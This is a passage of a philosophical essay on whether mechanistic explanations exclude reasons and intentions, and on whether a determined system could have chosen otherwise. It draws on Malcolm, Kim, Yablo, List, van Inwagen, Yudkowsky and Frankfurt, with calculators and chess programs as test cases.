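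Malcolm adds that nobody could consistently assert that the finished science is true. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, and if the science is true, nobody has intentions. He compares this with saying "I am unconscious", which is false whenever anyone says it. The cases differ because other people can truthfully say that I am unconscious, but nobody could truthfully assert the science. He does not think this proves the science false. In a postscript he admits that he has not really proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other, and he hopes to provoke a convincing defense of the opposite view.

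The paradox about asserting mechanism arises only if the earlier argument is right that a neural explanation of a movement rules out an explanation by desire. If both can explain the same movement, people who believe in a complete neural explanation of behavior can still have intentions and assert that belief. Whether both can explain it depends on whether the man would have climbed even without the desire.

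### What would have happened without the desire

The man's neural states can be enough to make him climb even if he would not have climbed without wanting his hat. Similarly, a current is enough to light a lamp, but the lamp would not have lit if nobody had pressed the switch, because there would have been no current. Alvin Goldman made a similar point about desires in "The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose" (1969). He agreed that a desire can normally cause an act only if the act would not have happened without it. But suppose the laws of nature connect the man's neural state with his wanting the hat, so that neither occurs without the other. If he had not wanted his hat, he would have been in a different neural state, and he might have stayed on the ground.

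Malcolm had anticipated replies of this sort, including the claim that the intention to climb simply is the neural state. He answers that we could verify this only by finding out whether the intention is located in the brain, which he thinks makes no sense. This seems too quick, since physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules without first finding out where the temperature was.

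Another reply is that the neural state causes both the intention and the climbing. On this view, called epiphenomenalism, the intention is a side effect with no influence on what the man does. Malcolm objects that it would then be conceivable for people always to do exactly what they intended not to do, which he considers absurd.

Goldman's reply may not avoid epiphenomenalism. A barometer falls before a storm, and if it had not fallen there would probably have been no storm, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, a desire that goes along with a neural state might not cause the action. Williamson makes this charge against both Goldman and Daniel Dennett.

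In "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973), Dennett considers a man whose arm goes up. We assume that he is signalling to someone, perhaps a waiter, but withdraw this explanation when a neurophysiologist tells us that a freak epileptic discharge contracted his muscles. Finding a mechanism is not in itself a reason to withdraw it. Suppose the neurophysiologist instead gave us twenty volumes about the pathways in the man's brain. They would presumably describe how light from the waiter's jacket reached the man's eyes and how this combined with the traces of earlier meals in restaurants. Nothing in them would give us a reason to deny that he was calling the waiter. Dennett argues that a mechanical explanation does not assume that the man is rational, but does not assume that he is irrational either.

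Williamson can't see what difference the extra detail makes, since the movement results from physical causes in either case. But the causes depend on different things. The epileptic discharge would have raised the man's arm even in an empty room, whereas the processes described in the twenty volumes would not have. Watson has a similar doubt about arguments from phobias. If a phobia keeps someone from undressing, we doubt that they were able to undress, and some philosophers infer that we would excuse everyone if we knew the causes of all behavior. Watson suspects they are generalizing from a few cases in which we excuse the person for some reason other than that their behavior was caused.

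One of Malcolm's own examples supports Dennett. A small boy misses a ball and runs after it. A technician can predict every movement of his limbs from his neural states, without regard to where the ball is. "What is worse", Malcolm adds, the technician might be able to control the movements by altering those states. But control and prediction differ in whether the boy's running depends on the ball. If the technician is controlling him, the boy would run the same way even if the ball had rolled somewhere else. If the technician is only predicting, a different path of the ball would have changed what the boy saw, and therefore the neural states used for the prediction, so he would still have run after the ball.

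### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim was not satisfied with the reply that the desire and the neural state go together. If each is enough to explain the climb, we need to know how they are related. In "Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion" (1989), he argued that no event can have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. In later books, especially *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he developed this into the exclusion argument, which can be stated as five claims that cannot all be true. Suppose a committee member raises an arm to vote.

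- Efficacy: the member's intention to vote causes the arm to go up. Epiphenomenalists deny this, and the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accept only a weaker version.
- Distinctness: the intention is not identical with any neural state or other physical state. People who identify mental states with brain states reject this.
- Closure: if a bodily movement has a cause at all, it has a sufficient physical cause. The philosopher Helen Steward and the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell oppose this picture of the body.
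- Exclusion: an event that has a sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, unless it is overdetermined, like the death of a man whom two bullets hit at once, each of them fatal. Goldman has to reject this. So do Stephen Yablo, and Christian List and Peter Menzies, who explain in more detail what is wrong with it.
- No overdetermination: bodily movements are not regularly overdetermined in this way. Some philosophers reply that double causes are harmless when one of them depends on the other, as an intention depends on the brain.

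Some neural state is sufficient for the arm to go up (Closure), and the intention is different from that state (Distinctness). Exclusion and No overdetermination then imply that the intention can't also be a cause, which contradicts Efficacy.

Kim rejected Distinctness where he could, including for beliefs and desires. He thought we can define them by what they do and then identify them, in each creature, with whatever physical states do it. The usual argument for Distinctness is that the same intention can occur in different neural states. Two members who both intend to vote yes will not have exactly the same pattern of nerve activity, and neither will one member at two meetings. We say that each pattern realizes the intention.

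### Red, scarlet and a pecking pigeon

In "Mental Causation" (1992), Yablo describes a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She is shown a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. The triangle's being scarlet, a shade of red, was sufficient for her to peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle and ignored a blue one. If Exclusion applied here, the fact that being scarlet was sufficient would mean that being red was not a cause, which is plainly wrong.

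Yablo proposes that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means that it should contain everything the effect needed and nothing more. To check whether C is proportional to E, we compare it with less specific and more specific alternatives:

- C is required for E if nothing less specific than C would have been enough. The triangle's merely having a color would not have made Sophie peck, so a color such as red was required.
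- C is enough for E if nothing more specific than C was necessary. The triangle did not have to be scarlet, so its being red was enough.

Red was required and enough, while scarlet was enough but not required, since any red would have done. Red and scarlet are not rival causes, because being scarlet is a way of being red. Yablo thinks being in a certain neural state is similarly a way of having an intention. The member would still have raised an arm if the intention had occurred in a slightly different neural state, so the intention is proportional to the movement and the exact neural state is too specific.

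The comparison with colors is imperfect. Scarlet and crimson differ in hue, which is also what makes them both red, but two neural states that realize the same intention may differ in ways unrelated to intentions, such as the exact timing of some impulses. Yablo needs the comparison only to explain why a state and its realizer do not compete as causes, and proportionality does not depend on it.

A bigger problem is that proportionality can favor strange causes. Suppose Sophie also pecks when somebody tickles her chin. Then "she saw something red or somebody tickled her" covers more of her pecking than "she saw something red" does, but nobody would accept it as the cause of her pecking at the triangle. Laura Franklin-Hall raised a problem of this kind in 2016. Yablo's defenders have to add that a cause must be a reasonably unified condition, and it is hard to say what makes a condition unified.

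It would also be odd to deny that the triangle's scarlet color had anything to do with the pecking. We could say instead that scarlet was a cause too, and that red merely gives the better explanation. This would still be enough to reject Exclusion, since the pecking would have two causes without being overdetermined in the way a man's death from two bullets is.

### How boiling water cracks a flask

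Jackson and Pettit concede more to Kim. In "Program Explanation" (1990), they discuss a closed glass flask that cracks because the water inside it is boiling. A particular molecule, or a small group of them, breaks the glass by striking it with enough momentum to break a bond. The water's temperature doesn't strike anything, but at that temperature some molecule is almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking, much as a computer program ensures that suitable events happen in the circuits without itself moving any electrons.

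Unlike a description of the molecule alone, a program explanation shows that another molecule would soon have broken the glass if that one had missed. Similarly, the member's intention to vote ensures that some pattern of nerve activity will raise the arm, though the pattern itself causes the movement. An observer who knew only the pattern would not know that the arm would have gone up even without it.

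Kim would reply that ensuring is not causing, and that Jackson and Pettit have given up Efficacy in the sense that matters. But if only the lowest level causes anything, nerve impulses cause nothing either, since they consist of charged atoms crossing membranes. Ned Block pointed out in 2003 that if physics has no lowest level, then on that view nothing has causal power. So a reason may have as good a claim to be a cause as a nerve impulse or the heat of boiling water. This is a good defense of explaining acts by reasons, but it doesn't show that an intention can be a cause in a stricter sense.

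### Raising an arm to vote

List and Menzies claim more for intentions in "Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle" (2009). They define a cause as something that makes a difference to whether the effect occurs. As List puts the account in his article on artificial intelligence, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true, that is, two claims about what would happen if things were different:

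1. If the person did not have the mental state, they would not perform the action.
2. If the person had the mental state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

His example is his own intention to vote yes in a committee. Without it he would not raise his arm, and with it he would also raise his arm at similar meetings. The circumstances have to be similar because nobody would expect him to raise his arm if it were in plaster. We can compare his intention with two other possible causes.

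| Possible cause | Would the arm stay down without it? | Would the arm go up with it in similar circumstances? |
|---|---|---|
| The intention to vote yes | Yes | Yes |
| The exact pattern of nerve activity | No, a slightly different pattern would realize the same intention | Yes |
| Being awake | Yes | No, people who are awake often vote no |

Only the intention passes both tests. This reverses Kim's conclusion, because the exact pattern of nerve activity that was supposed to exclude the intention is not the difference-making cause. List and Menzies do not claim that this always happens. It depends on whether the effect would still occur if the brain realized the mental state slightly differently. Suppose a member is so undecided that the slightest change in nerve activity would keep the arm down, even with the intention to vote yes still present. The intention then fails the second test,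 and the exact pattern may be what made the difference. So whether an intention or a neural state causes a given action is partly a question for brain research.

Malcolm thought desires would fail the first test if neuroscience were complete. He assumed, in effect, that we can remove the man's desire for his hat and keep his neural state as it was. If the neural state realizes the desire, we cannot remove the desire without changing the neural state.

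List also cites the philosopher John Campbell, who puts a similar idea in terms of control variables. A control variable is a quantity whose changes systematically change an outcome, as turning the volume knob changes how loud a radio is. Campbell argues that psychological states are control variables for what people do, and that there are none at the physical level. If somebody convinces the committee member that the proposal is a waste of money, the arm will probably stay down. Altering nerve cells one at a time would be a much harder way to get this result, because the same change in a cell could help, hinder or do nothing, depending on the state of the others.

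Campbell's denial that there are any physical control variables seems too strong, since a larger dose of an anesthetic systematically reduces movement. But anesthetics affect nearly everything a person does. No known substance, at any dose, makes people vote yes on one proposal while leaving them free to vote no on the next.

### Objections to difference-making

A cause can fail to make a difference to its effect when there is a backup cause. Suppose the person in the next seat wants the proposal to pass and will pull the member's arm up if it stays down. The member raises the arm without help. The member's intention clearly caused this, but the arm would have gone up even without the intention. List and Menzies can answer that we should hold other things fixed, including the neighbor's inaction, in which case the arm would have stayed down without the intention.

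Someone who agrees with Malcolm may ask why we should not hold the neural state fixed as well. We cannot, because the neural state that realizes the intention cannot occur without it, whereas the neighbor can sit still whether or not the member has the intention. This seems right, but the counterfactuals alone then do not settle the dispute, because we also need the claim that neural states realize intentions, which an epiphenomenalist would not accept.

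Kim's deeper objection was that causing something means producing it through a continuous process from cause to effect, and that making a difference is not enough. A gardener who goes on holiday and forgets the plants makes a difference to whether they die, but nothing passes from the gardener to the plants. If intentions make a difference only in this way, then on Kim's view they do not cause our arms to move.

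Jonathan Schaffer has argued that requiring causes to push their effects would exclude too much. A muscle contracts when calcium removes a block between two kinds of protein filament, which then pull on each other using energy already in the muscle. The nerve impulse triggers the movement but does not supply the push. If causes must always push, then neural states do not cause arms to rise either, and Kim's argument no longer has a neural cause that competes with the intention.

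A physical cause can also pass both of List's tests. We could take the whole set of nerve activity patterns that realize the intention to vote yes, rather than the exact pattern that occurred. If any pattern in the set occurred, the arm would go up, and if none did, it would stay down. But the only known way to pick out this set is to ask which patterns realize the intention. Dennett's Martians had the same problem with the many different movements that can place an order for shares. If researchers found a simple physical description of the set, they would have learned what the intention is in physical terms. That would give them little reason to think the intention never caused anything.

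In a debate published as *Free Will: Real or Illusion* (2020), List admits that a successful theory of human behavior that made no use of choice would undermine his case. His opponent, the philosopher Gregg Caruso, concedes that mental states sometimes cause what people do, and even that people make choices. He denies only that anyone deserves praise or blame for those choices, since factors beyond our control ultimately produce both us and our conduct. If Caruso is right, a defense of mental causation doesn't restore the kind of responsibility that Pereboom and Galen Strawson attack. But it does answer the worry that the shopper's desire for the best stockings had nothing to do with how her hand moved.

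### Why the calculator shows 5

The same defenses work for the calculator. It shows 5 because someone entered 2 and 3. If they had entered 2 and 4, it would have shown 6, and if they enter 2 and 3 again tomorrow, it will show 5. The exact state of the transistors fails the first test, since a slightly warmer chip with different currents would have shown the same 5. Yablo would look for a still less specific cause. "Because the numbers add up to 5" fits the display even better, since six pairs of one-digit numbers add up to 5, counting 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 separately. Jackson and Pettit could say that entering the numbers programs for the 5.

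Causes above the level of circuits or nerve cells are common. Thermostats, boiling water and traffic jams all have them. This can reassure anyone who feared that mechanism would abolish reasons, but it gives no grounds for thinking that only agents have reasons.

It also counts against a quick argument for excluding machines. *Malcolm's Argument*, a page of teaching notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, extends the argument about the ladder to machines. It concludes that no machine acts autonomously, because all machine behavior has a mechanical explanation, and behavior with such an explanation cannot also have the explanation by goals and beliefs that autonomy requires. But if a mechanical explanation does not displace the reasons of the man on the ladder, it would not displace a machine's reasons either, if it has any. So something other than the calculator's mechanical workings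 must explain why it does not make choices.

The calculator and the voter differ in which higher-level states make the difference to what they do. The calculator's display depends on the numbers entered, but not on what follows from displaying a 5. If a shop lost money every time its calculator showed a 5, the calculator would still show 5 after 2 + 3. But if the chair announces that today a raised arm counts as a vote against the proposal, a member who wants the proposal to pass will keep the arm down, and one who has just come to dislike it will raise the arm. The member's movement depends on what the member believes it will achieve and on whether the member wants that result, and no setting of the calculator plays the role of that belief or that desire.

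Heyes and Dickinson looked for evidence that rats' actions depend on their beliefs and desires. A rat that stops pressing a lever when its food is spoiled shows some of this dependence, while an epileptic discharge shows none, although it occurs in a human brain. A chess program's moves depend in a similar way on how it scores positions, but theories of causation don't help to decide whether those scores count as desires.

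Campbell's idea helps explain why nobody can persuade a calculator. The calculator's control variables are its keys, and it has no beliefs that could change the effect of pressing them. A member's beliefs can change how she responds to hearing that the proposal is expensive. She may still vote for it if she had expected it to cost even more.

### Whether agents need an open future

Some philosophers think that all this leaves out what matters most about agents. Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that an agent is something that settles what happens to its own body. When a dog wanders across a room, it is up to the dog at each moment whether to go on or stop. If determinism were true, the state of the world long before the dog was born would already have settled every step, so there would be nothing left for the dog to settle. Her argument is roughly this:

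1. If determinism is true, the future is not open.
2. If there are animals that move themselves, the future is open.
3. There are animals that move themselves.
4. Therefore, determinism is false.

Steward's claim differs from the usual argument that determinism would take away free will, because it is about agency in general and covers many animals that nobody would blame for anything. On her view, neither a calculator nor a person would settle anything in a deterministic world. She also rejects the idea that an animal's parts do everything and the animal itself does nothing. She thinks that a whole animal can affect what happens among its parts, which conflicts with Closure.

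A compatibilist can accept that agents settle things but deny that determinism would stop them. Adding 2 and 3 settles what the calculator shows, even if someone could have predicted the result. Likewise, earlier events might have settled that the dog would cross the room by settling that it would want to. Steward would say that the dog is then only a stage through which the earlier causes pass. But that complaint applies equally to the calculator's circuits, and nobody concludes that the circuits make no difference to the display.

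In *Mechanical Choices*, List (2023) borrows Steward's language of settling and agrees that a free choice must still be open before the agent makes it. Unlike Steward, he thinks the choice can be open at the level of agents even if physics has fixed what every particle does. He calls this agential possibility.

Steward's argument is also awkward because it seems to refute determinism, a claim about physics, by observing that animals move themselves. If physicists discovered that determinism is true, most people would be more likely to doubt that a dog needs an open future to cross a room by itself than to conclude that no dog had ever done so.

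Mitchell, a neurogeneticist at Trinity College Dublin, relies more on biology in *Free Agents* (2023). He argues that physics does not fix what happens next, because of quantum events and the constant random jostling of molecules, and that this leaves room for a living thing's organization to influence it. Evolution has shaped that organization so that creatures do what is good for them for reasons of their own. Nerve cells respond to overall patterns in the signals they receive and ignore much of the detail, so what a pattern means to the animal can determine what happens next. Nervous systems also use their own noise, for example to vary an animal's behavior when it has no good reason to prefer one option.

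Much of this does not require indeterminism. A deterministic nerve cell can ignore detail just as well as a random one. The point that many detailed patterns have the same effect is very close to List and Menzies's reason for treating the intention, rather than the exact neural state, as the difference-making cause. Useful noise does not have to be truly random either. If the chess program that breaks ties with a radioactive source used digits of pi instead, its opponents would never notice, and it is hard to believe that replacing the digits with the source would turn the program into an agent.

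Indeterminism alone doesn't make something an agent. A. J. Ayer, whom Williamson quotes, argued that if my choice is an accident, it is irrational to hold me responsible for it, and if it is not an accident, it presumably has a causal explanation, which leads back to determinism. Williamson hopes to escape this dilemma by requiring that physics leave an action undetermined, that the agent's reasons make sense of it, and that the agent cause it in something like a special sense of "cause". Steward and Mitchell likewise hold that the animal itself settles what physics leaves open.

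Even if the laws of physics don't determine what happens, they may fix how likely each outcome is, and that may leave too little open for agents to settle what they do. Suppose the laws give a 70% chance that a voter's arm goes up when the voter's brain is in a certain state. Among a thousand voters with brains in that state, about 700 will raise an arm. If the voters' own settling of whether to raise an arm changes this proportion, the laws gave the wrong chances. If the proportion always stays near 70%, then either the settling adds nothing to the chances or it agrees with them by an astonishing coincidence. Pereboom has raised this objection against the idea that agents are a special kind of cause.

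Mitchell could say that the chances depend on how the whole brain is organized, and that this organization embodies the voter's reasons. That is plausible, but the same could be true of a determined brain, in which every chance is 0 or 1. To show that agents need an undetermined world, he would have to find something that a brain's organization can do only if the brain is undetermined.

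## Whether a determined system could have chosen otherwise

If determinism is true, the state of the world a million years ago and the laws of nature fixed that a woman would take tea this morning. Many people would conclude that she had no real choice, because they think choosing tea requires that she could have taken coffee. Some compatibilists reply that she could have, in the sense of "could" that matters, but they disagree about what that sense is. On some of their proposals, a calculator that showed another number could also have shown a 6.

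### The consequence argument

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument against compatibilism in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Roughly, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and neither of these is up to us, so our acts aren't up to us either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets out a formal version in which "Np" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. It relies on two rules:

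- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then Np.
- Beta: if Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq.

Beta looks plausible. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes next year, or about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends. Let H describe the complete state of the world before there were any agents, L be the laws of nature, and P be the truth that the person takes tea.

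1. If determinism is true, it is logically necessary that if H and L, then P.
2. It is therefore logically necessary that if H, then (if L then P).
3. N(if H, then (if L then P)), by Alpha.
4. NH, since nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(if L then P), by Beta from 3 and 4.
6. NL, since nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, by Beta from 5 and 6.

P can be any truth. If the argument works, nobody in a deterministic world has a choice about the tea, and not even the person who pressed the keys has a choice about the 5 on the calculator's display.

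Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in Beta in 1996. Beta implies that if nobody has a choice about either of two facts, nobody has a choice about their both being true. Suppose nobody tosses a certain fair coin, though someone could have. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody could have made sure of heads by tossing it. The same is true of tails. But someone did have a choice about whether the coin landed neither heads nor tails, because tossing it would have made it land one way or the other.

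Van Inwagen accepted this counterexample in 2000 and changed the meaning of N. The new version requires that nobody could ever have done anything such that, if they had done it, p might have been false. If someone had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so "the coin does not land heads" no longer qualifies and the counterexample fails. *How to Make Beta Better* argues that the revised argument is logically valid. Compatibilists therefore have more reason to question its premises about the past and the laws.

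In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), David Lewis imagines that he kept his hand down during a vote in a deterministic world. If he had raised it, either the remote past or the laws would have been different, so being able to raise it seems to give him an incredible power over one or the other. Lewis answers that he could have raised his hand, and that if he had, a law would have been broken slightly earlier. It does not follow that raising his hand would itself have broken a law or caused anything else to break one, and only the ability to do that would be incredible.

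This is a good reply, but it shows only that the argument does not prove its conclusion. Compatibilists still have to explain what it means for someone to be able to do what they were never going to do.

### If she had wanted to

According to G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912), "she could have taken coffee" may mean only that she would have taken it if she had chosen to. Others put the condition in terms of wanting or trying. Determinism is compatible with all of these claims, since it doesn't rule out that she would have taken coffee if her wants had been different. These accounts also give compatibilists a reason to reject Beta. If she had tried to change the past or the laws of nature, she would have failed, but if she had tried to take coffee, she would have succeeded. On these accounts, then, she had a choice about the drink, even though it followed from things she had no choice about. Incompatibilists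 reply that they are more confident of Beta than of any such account of "could".

Keith Lehrer gave the standard counterexample in *Cans without Ifs* (1968). Somebody offers him a bowl of small red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He is physically able to take one, so he would have taken one if he had chosen to. But his aversion makes him unable to choose to, so it seems he could not have taken one.

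We could add that the person must also have been able to want the sweet, but then we need to explain this second "able". If it means that he would have wanted the sweet had he wanted to want it, we need to explain in turn whether he was able to have that further desire.

J. L. Austin had raised the opposite objection to the conditional account in *Ifs and Cans* (1956). A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he thinks he could have holed it. He tried and missed, so it is not true that he would have holed it on that occasion if he had tried, yet he may be right that he could have.

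Later compatibilists have offered more elaborate conditionals, many of them about what a person would do across a range of circumstances. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, argue from the repeated failure of conditional accounts that probably none will succeed. List also thinks the classical account is not robust enough. Still, Lehrer's example does little to show that the tea drinker was unable to take coffee. If she had learned that the tea was stale, she would have wanted coffee and taken it, whereas no such information would have enabled Lehrer to take a sweet. Her ability seems to depend partly on the responsiveness to reasons that Pettit and Smith describe.

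The calculator fails this test because it has no desires that could have been different. It would have shown a 6 if someone had entered 2 + 4, but that isn't enough, since a stone that rolled left would also have rolled right on a different slope. The chess program is harder to judge. It would have played another move if it had scored the positions differently, so whether it passes depends on whether its scores are desires.

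### Options not yet ruled out

Yudkowsky explains "could" by how a simple planning program works. The program begins with the present situation and a list of actions. It labels a situation "reachable" if it has found a series of actions that leads there, and it continues until it finds a way to the goal. Similarly, if you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, then you can break the window. Yudkowsky points out that the program has to treat the actions themselves as available from the beginning, because otherwise it would have nothing to search.

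He thinks human brains do something similar, and that the label feels like a fact about the world. In his view, the labels are compatible with physics allowing only one future. People see a contradiction because they take a single future to mean that every action except one is impossible. A man who would never choose to jump off a cliff could jump, since jumping is among the actions his planning can consider, though the way his brain makes decisions may make it physically impossible that he will.

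He also distinguishes this sense of "could" from the one used for probability. Someone who says "I could have a heart attack at any time" has a reasonable worry, but someone who says "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" is claiming a very strange ability.

David McAllester, a professor of artificial intelligence, made a similar proposal in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005). He argued that a chess program could make a move in the sense that the move is a legal option for it. A reader called Homin objected that a thrown rock would then have free will, since it has the "option" of going in different directions. Legality is not enough, because the rules of chess allow the same moves to a program that only looks up its answers. Yudkowsky has a better answer to Homin, which is that nothing in the rock represents the directions it doesn't take. The calculator also fails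 his test, because nothing in it represents showing a 6 as an option.

Being able to do something takes more than labelling it reachable when planning, because the label can be wrong. John Locke described a man who was carried into a room while asleep and locked in with a person he had been longing to see. He wakes and gladly stays. When planning, he may label leaving as reachable, although the door is locked. Yudkowsky allows for this error because he explains "could" as having found actions that would lead to the result if one took them, and whether the man's actions would get him out depends on whether the door is locked.

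Yudkowsky's account has more trouble with Lehrer's sweets. Taking a sweet is as simple as jumping off a cliff, and in both cases something in the person's brain ensures that he will not choose to do it. Yet the man at the cliff seems only unwilling, while the man with the sweets seems unable. To distinguish them, we would again have to ask which reasons could change their minds. Yudkowsky explains very well why a deterministic agent has to treat several actions as possible, but he explains less well which of those actions it really could take.

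### Evaluating an act that will not happen

A planning program in a deterministic world will output only one action, but it has to work out what would follow from the others. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask what such reasoning could mean. If the program is a fixed procedure with a fixed input, it is logically impossible for it to give a different output, just as it is for 2 + 3 to equal 6.

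The usual solution is to draw a diagram of causes and effects, cut the links between the action and its causes, and set the action to each possible value in turn. This works if we can treat the action as a single item in the diagram, but it is harder when the agent is a collection of transistors or nerve cells with no clear boundary.

Soares and Fallenstein consider another method, which uses logical proofs. Suppose an agent can output High, Medium or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. An evaluator starts with the highest payoff and looks for a proof of a statement such as "if the agent outputs Medium, the payoff is 3". It recommends the first action for which it finds a proof. But suppose the agent always outputs Low.

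1. The evaluator considers Medium before High.
2. It can prove that the agent does not output Medium.
3. In standard logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the evaluator can also prove that if the agent outputs Medium, the payoff is 3.
4. It therefore recommends Medium, although High is better.

The method does better when an agent uses it to evaluate itself. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best payoff. It would then have to take either that action, which would contradict the first proof, or another action that it had proved to lead to the best payoff. So either the agent takes an action that actually leads to the best payoff, or there is no action that it can prove it won't take. This is a precise example of Yudkowsky's point that an agent's options stay open while it is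 deciding. However, Soares and Fallenstein did not claim to have found a satisfactory general method.

A similar problem affects Lewis's answer to the consequence argument. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow illustrates the problem with two bets offered to someone who is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them.

| | Payout if nothing violates a law | Payout if something does |
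|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Suppose you know that bet A will pay you $10 if you take it and bet B will pay you $1 if you take it. You should obviously take A. But suppose also that if you had chosen differently, something would have violated a law of nature, and that this would have changed the payoffs. If you take A, B would have paid $11. If you take B, A would have paid nothing. B therefore looks better in both cases, so causal decision theory, which recommends the act that would bring about the best results, tells you to take B even though you know it will pay only $1. If we suppose instead that the past would have been different, similar bets on the past cause the same problem.

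Gallow's solution is to hold fixed whatever your choice does not causally influence, including the laws and the distant past. This requires rejecting a principle that most theories accept, which is that if two things would each have been true, then whatever they jointly imply would also have been true. Gallow has to reject it because, in a deterministic world, the same laws and the same past jointly imply that you made the same choice. That is a major concession, but the bets suggest that we already hold the laws and the past fixed in ordinary planning.

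### One state of mind, two futures

List wants a "could" that is more than a conditional or a label. He set out his idea of agential possibility in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2014). Many physical states of a person and her surroundings can realize the same agent-level state, which we describe only in terms of attitudes and actions. To see what follows, suppose that a and b are complete physical states and that the laws allow each only one successor.

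| Physical state now | Only possible successor | State of the agent now | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | Deciding between tea and coffee | Takes tea |
| b | d | Deciding between tea and coffee | Takes coffee |

If the world is in state a, c must follow, and coffee is physically impossible. But the description "deciding between tea and coffee" fits both a and b, so it leaves both drinks open. If the histories leading to a and b were also the same at the level of agents, then on List's definition the person in state a can take coffee, although she will not. The model is, without contradiction, deterministic at the physical level and indeterministic at the level of agents.

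List argues in *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019) that van Inwagen confuses two levels, because his premises about the past and the laws of nature concern physics, while his conclusion concerns what agents can do.

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that List's definition assumes what he needs to prove. The definition counts a future as open to an agent if it fits the agent's past, whatever the physical past may be, and incompatibilists deny that this is enough. Birch also extends van Inwagen's argument to both levels by adding the premise that nobody can change which physical states realize which states of an agent. The physical past, the laws and this link between the levels together imply that the person takes tea. If agents can do only what is also physically possible, she cannot take coffee.

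List can reject that last condition, and his model shows that he can do so consistently. But this leaves the two sides with different definitions and no obvious way to choose between them. Galeazzi and Rendsvig similarly conclude in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will* that the model is formally consistent but falls short of its philosophical goal. Sekatskaya (2024) writes in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* that incompatibilists hold fixed the whole past and the laws, while classical compatibilists also consider situations in which the agent's psychological states are different. List does nearly the opposite of the classical compatibilists, since he keeps the agent's psychological history fixed and lets the physical details vary.

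Another objection is that any system is open if we describe it vaguely enough. If we know only that someone has asked a calculator to add two one-digit numbers, the display could show anything from 0 to 18. List answers with the test he applied to the chess computer, which is whether treating the system as an agent is clearly the better explanation. The calculator fails this test because we can easily find out which keys someone pressed, and the key presses explain the display much better than attributing options to the calculator does.

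This rules out the calculator, but openness alone does little to distinguish systems that choose from those that don't. "The coin is spinning in the air" also leaves two outcomes open, and we rarely have a more useful description of a coin. Coins have no beliefs or desires, which is why they don't choose. List can accept this, since he also requires intentional agency and difference-making causes for free will.

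### Whether openness is only luck

Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that List's openness may take control away from the agent. Suppose the description of the person includes everything she believes and wants, and that on balance she clearly prefers tea. Then states a and b differ only in something like the timing of a few nerve impulses, and in state b this makes her take coffee against her preference. That seems more like a slip than a freedom worth having. If a and b instead differ in how much she likes tea, the description left out something psychological, and once we include it, only one drink may remain possible.

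The first alternative is harmless if the agent has no preference, since it then hardly matters what breaks the tie, but it is much worse if she has excellent reasons for one option. Kokko proposes separating the options from whatever selects among them. Only the agent's own deliberation should rule out an option, and her reasons should determine the result. A kleptomaniac lacks freedom because she steals regardless of her reasons, so stealing is effectively her only option.

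Van Inwagen thought that nobody could deliberate while believing that only one option is possible. Kokko replies that people can expect to compare their options, find the best one and take it, as long as they don't yet know which it is. If they expected any option to remain possible after deliberating, it would be hard to see why they deliberated. This reply is convincing, but it brings List's theory close to Yudkowsky's, in which a deterministic procedure selects from options that it has not yet ruled out.

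### Jones, Black and Luther

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that the ability to do otherwise may not matter to moral responsibility. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something but would prefer not to intervene. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will make sure, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain, that Jones decides to do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

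Some philosophers reply that Jones still had one alternative, because he could have shown the sign that would have made Black step in. Others ask how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, and incompatibilists will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided differently after giving it. These replies may save the principle that responsibility requires alternatives, but they do not explain why Black, who did nothing, should affect whether Jones made a choice.

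When the authorities asked Martin Luther in 1521 to renounce his criticism of the Church, he allegedly answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett accepts that Luther could not have done otherwise but thinks he still acted freely. List replies that Luther could have renounced his views, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do.

That is a natural interpretation of Luther, but it does not help with Jones, because Black would have blocked Jones's alternative whatever Jones valued. It also lets Kokko object that if Luther might have recanted with all his convictions unchanged, he was lucky that he did not. Luther presumably meant that his convictions ruled out recanting.

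Frankfurt's example does not make the calculator any more like a person. We could add a spare circuit that would force the display to show 5 if the main circuit were about to show anything else. The spare circuit would not affect how the main circuit produced the 5, just as Black did not affect how Jones decided. If Jones chose and the calculator did not, the difference must come from the processes that actually took place in them.

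### What philosophers and other people think

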